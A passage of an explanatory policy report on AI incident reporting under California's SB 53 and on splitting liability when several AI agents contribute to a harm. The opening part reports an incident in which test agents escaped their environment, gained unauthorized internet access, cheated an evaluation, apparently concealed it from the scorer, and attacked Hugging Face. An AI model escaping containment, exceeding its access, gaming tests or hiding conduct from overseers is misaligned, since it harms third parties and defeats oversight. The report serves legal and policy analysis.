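- unauthorized access to a frontier model's parameters, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become reality
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
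- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

New York and Illinois use the same definition. Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, observe that the first three categories require actual harm of a kind that did not occur here. The break-in injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage, so they examine the deception category one element at a time.

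**Deception.** The agents may have deceived OpenAI by getting around its restrictions to cheat on its test. But they may only have used every available means to finish their tasks, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Forlini later described attempts to conceal cheating from the automatic scoring system, which makes deception more plausible. A court would still have to decide whether misleading a scoring program counts as deceiving the developer.

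KQED reported that the law's exception for tests covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, as covering only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behavior, and their reading fits the wording better. ExploitGym measures hacking ability in a controlled setting and was not designed to make agents attack a real company.

**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to meet, because the harm to Hugging Face fell far short of mass injury or enormous damage. However, OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" and said it showed that loss of control was possible. That strengthens the case for reporting, but a greater possibility of losing control may not materially increase the risk of catastrophe.

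All of these elements must apply at once. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI was arguably under no duty to report, and the state agrees. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold".

Even if the definition had covered the early warnings, a report that met SB 53's usual 15-day deadline could have come too late.

| What OpenAI discovered | Date | Report due, if the law had applied |
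|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized communication and internet access | About 26 May | About 10 June |
| Suspicious activity linked to ExploitGym | 27 June | 12 July, during the attack |
| Security incident after the outage | 5 July | 20 July, after the attack |
| Link to Hugging Face | 20 July | 4 August |

Only a report on the events of late May would have reached the state before the attack. Officials would then have needed to understand how important those events were, which the company's own leaders had not done by July. Arnold and Llerena note that existing laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, so the state might not have learned enough to ask the right questions.

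### Attempts to close the gap

Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires companies to establish facts that a report is supposed to help uncover. It may take an investigation to determine whether an agent was deceptive or has made a catastrophe more likely. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody suffers harm. They also suggest including unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures. To limit the burden, companies could put less urgent events in periodic reports, and agencies could adjust the list of reportable events as they learn which ones matter.

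On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, including "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's internal security.

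This wording would cover the break-in at Hugging Face. It would less clearly cover the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI discovered on 5 July. A developer could therefore avoid reporting agents that had escaped their test environment, as long as they had not threatened another company. Arnold and Llerena's broader category of security failures would include that earlier warning.

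Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it gave the state several ways to act. The vetoed bill would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Audits might have exposed the weak response process. A shutdown mechanism would have helped less on 27 June, since nobody on call thought the test needed stopping. In July, Wiener had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 a strong law but thought more work remained.

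California has since enacted two laws on AI auditors, which Governor Newsom signed in September. They did not change the definition of a critical safety incident, and the state has until 2029 to set up the registry of auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Newsom also ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

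In November, Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, still listed better reporting of serious incidents as something California needed to achieve. At an oversight hearing on 27 October, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a package of bills for the next session, according to Leathley (2026) in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*. By early December 2026, lawmakers had not amended SB 53's definition.

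## Who should answer when several parties contribute to a harm

OpenAI built the agents that attacked Hugging Face, chose their tasks and ran the network they escaped from. People disagreed about what OpenAI had done wrong, but it was clear which company to sue. It is harder to tell which company to sue when one trains a model, another builds an agent on it and a third deploys the agent.

When several parties contribute to a harm, it helps to separate control from accountability. Control is the ability to prevent a harm, for example by retraining a model or switching off an agent. Accountability is the obligation to explain a harm, pay for it or accept punishment for it.

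Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, describe accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court or regulator, that can question, judge and sometimes punish it. They note that the accountable party need not have caused the harm directly. A society may choose it because it has money, can explain what happened or holds a senior position. For instance, a delivery company usually pays when its driver hits a parked car. Having to pay gives the company a reason to train its drivers, but if it had no way to influence them, making it pay would only shift the cost.

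Accountability did not match control in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts how ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped when the aircraft's angle to the airflow became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, so it sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

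Several parties could therefore have made the crash less likely. But American aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and Elish writes that courts have consistently upheld this, even though computers now do much of the flying.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands, now its usual name. So many officials contribute to a decision in a modern state that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) rejected the usual responses, which rely on hierarchy or collective responsibility. He instead asked whether each person helped cause the outcome and acted knowingly and freely.

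Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, uses these tests to reject some common excuses. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have," which would also excuse every possible replacement and leave nobody responsible. Ignorance of a mistake is a poor excuse for an executive who should have expected mistakes of that kind, for example because workers had strong incentives to finish quickly. Thompson also recommends describing outcomes narrowly. After an oil spill, investigators may be able to identify who skipped a safety precaution at the well even if they can't identify one person who caused all the damage.

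Even then, the harm may be much greater than all the individual faults added together. Thompson proposes appointing particular people to find and correct flaws in an organization's structure, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect the job. These overseers need to be independent and to have inside knowledge. The two requirements can conflict, because people often learn how an organization really works from friends inside it. OpenAI's promise to specify who can stop a test is a modest step in this direction. Three separate companies would find this harder, because they have no common management to appoint an overseer.

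The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computers in 1996. Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues explain that it arises at several levels: companies where nobody makes all the decisions, teams that each write part of a program, programs that depend on other programs, and hardware that may be at fault. Nissenbaum identified three more barriers to accountability. Developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while denying liability for them.

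Machine learning makes bugs a more plausible excuse. If a developer promises that a skin cancer detector will be right 94% of the time, it can call any missed cancer an expected error. If accuracy later falls well below 94%, the developer can call the decline a bug and avoid admitting that it tested the detector badly. Cooper and colleagues still consider tracing harm through reused models a solvable technical problem.

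### The nearest human

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over a technology but takes the blame for an accident involving it, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant during the partial meltdown of 1979. They had no direct display of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so they inferred it from another tank, got it wrong and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. In early headlines, the press blamed human error.

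In 2018 a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognize her, and Volvo's automatic braking did not work while that software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

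These people did make mistakes, so the complaint is that they received too much of the blame. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. In that case the blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and investigators had months to find the software error before the public heard of it. A few chosen cases cannot show how often operators are blamed unfairly, but they do suggest who is at risk when a company has a human approve an AI agent's actions. The retailer's employee who has less than 15 seconds to review each refund could easily become a moral crumple zone.

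### Beyond one or two steps

Thompson's officials mostly worked within one government. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue that AI now often depends on several organizations, each of which controls its own component and sends data to the others. A company usually knows only its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps the companies one step further away, a limit that Cobbe, Veale and Singh call the accountability horizon.

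Risk assessment is difficult because often no company knows both how a system was built and how people will use it. The supply chain can also change from one use to the next, as when a camera service calls a separate face recognition service only if it detects a face.

Large providers can use their position to keep control while avoiding responsibility. A provider with a million customers loses little if one leaves, but that customer may be unable to operate without the provider. The provider can therefore dictate a contract that lets it change or withdraw the service and disclaims liability for what happens when customers use it. European data protection law can reinforce this, because it probably treats the customer as the "controller", with the main legal responsibility, and the provider as a "processor" that merely follows instructions. Courts look at the facts rather than the contract,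 but only after someone brings a case.

Cobbe and colleagues had a similar objection to the draft EU AI Act. A customer that used a system for an unintended purpose could have taken on the builder's duties without access to the training data or the model, while the builder could have escaped those duties. The final Act generally requires the original provider to share information and give technical help in such cases. This reduces the problem, but the customer, as the new provider, still has the main duties.

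Cobbe and colleagues conclude that looking at one organization at a time is no longer enough. This is a good reason to assess whole supply chains, but it does not justify ending the duties of individual companies. They want each company to answer for the part it controls, but they offer no concrete method for dividing the responsibility.

### Three agents and a frozen pipe

Responsibility is even harder to divide when software chooses the suppliers. In a June 2026 post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, Srinivasan, a law student, considers a case in which one company's agent hands work to a second company's agent, which calls a third company's agent.

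Suppose a letting company uses an AI assistant to manage its rented houses and tells it to save energy in any that are empty. In January a tenant goes away for two weeks. The assistant picks a heating agent and a plumbing agent, each from a different developer, and asks them to work together. The heating agent will not turn off the heating unless a plumbing agent confirms the pipes are safe, so it asks whether they are at risk this week. The plumbing agent's instructions state that it assumes a heated house. It answers no, which is correct on that assumption. The heating agent then turns off the heating, a pipe freezes and bursts, and the water ruins $30,000 worth of the tenant's belongings.

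No agent could have done this alone. The assistant cannot operate a boiler, the plumbing agent does not operate any equipment, and the heating agent would have left the heating on without the plumbing agent's answer. Nobody at any of the companies chose this combination. The blame may well fall on an employee of the letting company, who received a message that the heating was off and the pipes were safe, along with 60 other messages that evening.

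In product liability law, American courts apply the component parts doctrine to products that contain parts from several manufacturers. Srinivasan points out that the doctrine assumes someone chose the parts in advance. If the assistant chose two agents its developer didn't know about, a court would have to decide whether the developer "assembled" a product from them. But the developer did design how the assistant chooses partners. A court could treat that design as the defect if a reasonable design would have checked whether the two agents made compatible assumptions.

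**Employer-style liability.** An employer generally answers for what its employees do at work. To apply this rule by analogy to the agents, the tenant would have to show who authorized their actions. The letting company authorized the assistant to save energy, but it did not know the plumbing agent existed.

Under joint liability, the tenant could sue all three developers for contributing to the same harm. Srinivasan objects that most systems of this kind do not record what agents tell one another, so the tenant could not prove what each developer had contributed. A record would show that the heating agent never mentioned its plan to turn off the heating. Even with that record, a negligence claim could fail if every developer had taken reasonable care, as can happen with emergent hazards.

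Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan objects that the law does not specify which of several companies loses this defense, but the quoted wording seems broad enough to cover all three developers and the letting company. A bigger problem is that each company can still blame another, so the law does not solve the problem of many hands.

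### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The tenant would have a better chance under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products placed on the market after that date, while older products remain under the previous rules. A directive does not normally let one private party sue another until national law puts it into effect, so the tenant's rights could depend on whether the country met the deadline.

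The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. The tenant would have to show a defect, the damage and a link between them, but not that a developer had been careless. In deciding whether the heating agent was defective, a court must consider how the agent and the products that work with it could foreseeably affect each other. The court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the tenant shows that the defect or link is likely. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the tenant can recover the full amount from any of them.

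Only people, not companies, can claim under these rules, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data. The letting company could not use them to recover the cost of repairing the house. The furniture retailer could not recover the $18,000 that its mismatched refund and fraud agents paid to fraudsters either, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses.

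### Five ways to divide the loss

One answer is that the party that could have avoided the harm most cheaply should pay for it, an idea associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Suppose the assistant's developer could check every pair of agents for conflicting assumptions for $200,000 a year. The plumbing agent's developer could add a question about heating for $8,000, and the heating agent's developer could state the planned temperature in its questions for $5,000. The heating agent's developer should then pay, which would encourage it to make the change. But a court can identify that developer only after an accident, and only with good records. Before the accident, none of the developers knew there was a problem, so none knew that it should be the one to fix it.

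Srinivasan suggests a presumption that could reduce this uncertainty. The developer of the coordinating agent, here the assistant, would bear the main responsibility unless it could show that someone else should. That developer would then have a reason to keep records and choose partners carefully, even though another party could make the repair more cheaply.

A legislator could instead make the developer of the underlying model liable, whoever else was involved. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, the problem of many hands has already led to arguments for strict liability, which does not depend on fault. A developer can repair a model once for all its customers and may be able to afford large claims. But it may know nothing about the use that caused the harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* objects that placing the whole burden on any one party makes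 that party liable for things it neither knows about nor controls. If one language model ran all three agents, its developer could have to pay for every burst pipe without being able to tell which agents were controlling boilers.

Holding the deployer liable is simpler for the victim. The tenant knows the letting company, has a contract with it and can sue it in a domestic court. The letting company also chose to have software manage the heating. But it cannot repair any of the agents, and making it bear the whole loss could protect the companies that can, which is Cobbe and colleagues' main worry.

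Under joint liability with later apportionment, the tenant gets paid first and the companies argue afterwards over how to split the bill. A court might, for example, assign 20% of the blame to the assistant's developer, 50% to the heating agent's and 30% to the plumbing agent's.

| Developer | Share of the $30,000 | Payment if the heating agent's developer is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | $6,000 | $12,000 |
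| Heating agent | $15,000 | $0 |
| Plumbing agent | $9,000 | $18,000 |

The last column assumes that the solvent companies split the missing $15,000 in proportion to their own shares. The tenant still receives the full amount, but would lose half of it if each company owed only its own share. But the two solvent companies pay twice what the court thought they should. Large companies might respond by refusing to let their agents work with those of small firms, which would give the largest providers even more power.

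Compulsory insurance would also protect the tenant if the developer went bankrupt. But insurers rely on most customers not making claims at the same time. If the same three agents managed 10,000 empty houses during one cold week, the claims could reach $300 million. Insurers might refuse to cover this or charge more than small developers could pay. Insurance also settles only who pays, so someone would still have to explain the accident and prevent the next one.

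Combining approaches looks better than relying on any one. Victims should be able to recover the full amount without first finding out which agent was at fault. This favors joint liability, backed by insurance where insurers will offer it. The companies could then divide the cost among themselves according to what each could have known and prevented. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes something similar for regulated industries. The company using the AI would remain primarily responsible, but regulators would also consider each supplier's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

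### What registration would add

Dividing responsibility for a harm depends on knowing which companies were involved. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes separate registers for models and agents.

The model register is meant to help governments understand what companies are building. Before deploying one of its most advanced models in a country, a developer would confidentially disclose the model's size, training data, test results, and known abilities and risks. Registration would not require meeting any safety standard. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that someone is allowed to work. The government could then quickly stop legal sales by suspending the registration.

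The register of agents would give people someone to sue. Companies already have to register an address for legal papers. Hadfield wants agents that act independently in markets to have a similar public record, linked to a responsible person or company if the law makes one liable. If people could eventually sue agents themselves, the agents would need assets or insurance to pay claims. An agent that broke the rules could lose its registration and therefore its customers.

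In the burst pipe case, the tenant could use the register of agents to find out who made the plumbing agent, but not what the heating agent had asked it to do. To provide that information, Srinivasan proposes that the law require a record of every handoff between agents, including the instructions, the output and the developer's identity. If the tenant suspected an inherited flaw, evidence of the models' lineage might also help. These records would not by themselves establish who was at fault, but without them a court might have little evidence.

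A register that applies only when a developer deploys a model would have missed OpenAI's unreleased prototype. Suspending a registered model would interrupt its safe uses, so a government might hesitate to suspend one that thousands of businesses needed. Hadfield leaves some design questions open, such as whether customers should check a model's registration every time they call it.

### Giving work to parties that own no AI

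The company that owns a system may not be the best party to manage its risks. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that policymakers rely too heavily on developers and deployers. It uses four criteria from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal for choosing who should do a regulatory task: independence, representativeness, expertise and operational capacity. AI companies have technical expertise and capacity, but they are not independent of their commercial interests and do not represent the people their products may hurt.

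The essay's main example is the abuse of intimate images. StopNCII and Take It Down work with victims and maintain databases that help companies recognize images to remove. Organizations that compile training data could use these databases to clean a dataset once, which would protect every model trained on it. A model's developer is better placed to block harmful outputs, but still needs outside help to define what counts as abuse. The essay also proposes that deployers assess only the risks of their own uses. A letting company, for example, would assess the risk of frozen pipes and leave the risk of biological weapons for others to assess.

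This is a strong argument for sharing control, but outsiders need money and access. The essay cites an estimate that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States could need hundreds of employees just to audit advanced models. Accountability is harder to share, because a small nonprofit could not compensate everyone hurt by an image missing from its database, and it might close the database if the law required it to pay. Companies could also use the nonprofit as a scapegoat if blaming it let them escape liability.

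The safer arrangement is for outsiders to do some of the prevention while the companies remain liable. An association of heating engineers, for example, could require any agent that asks about frozen pipes to state the planned temperature, and test agents for compliance. If a pipe still burst, the tenant would claim compensation from the companies, not the engineers.
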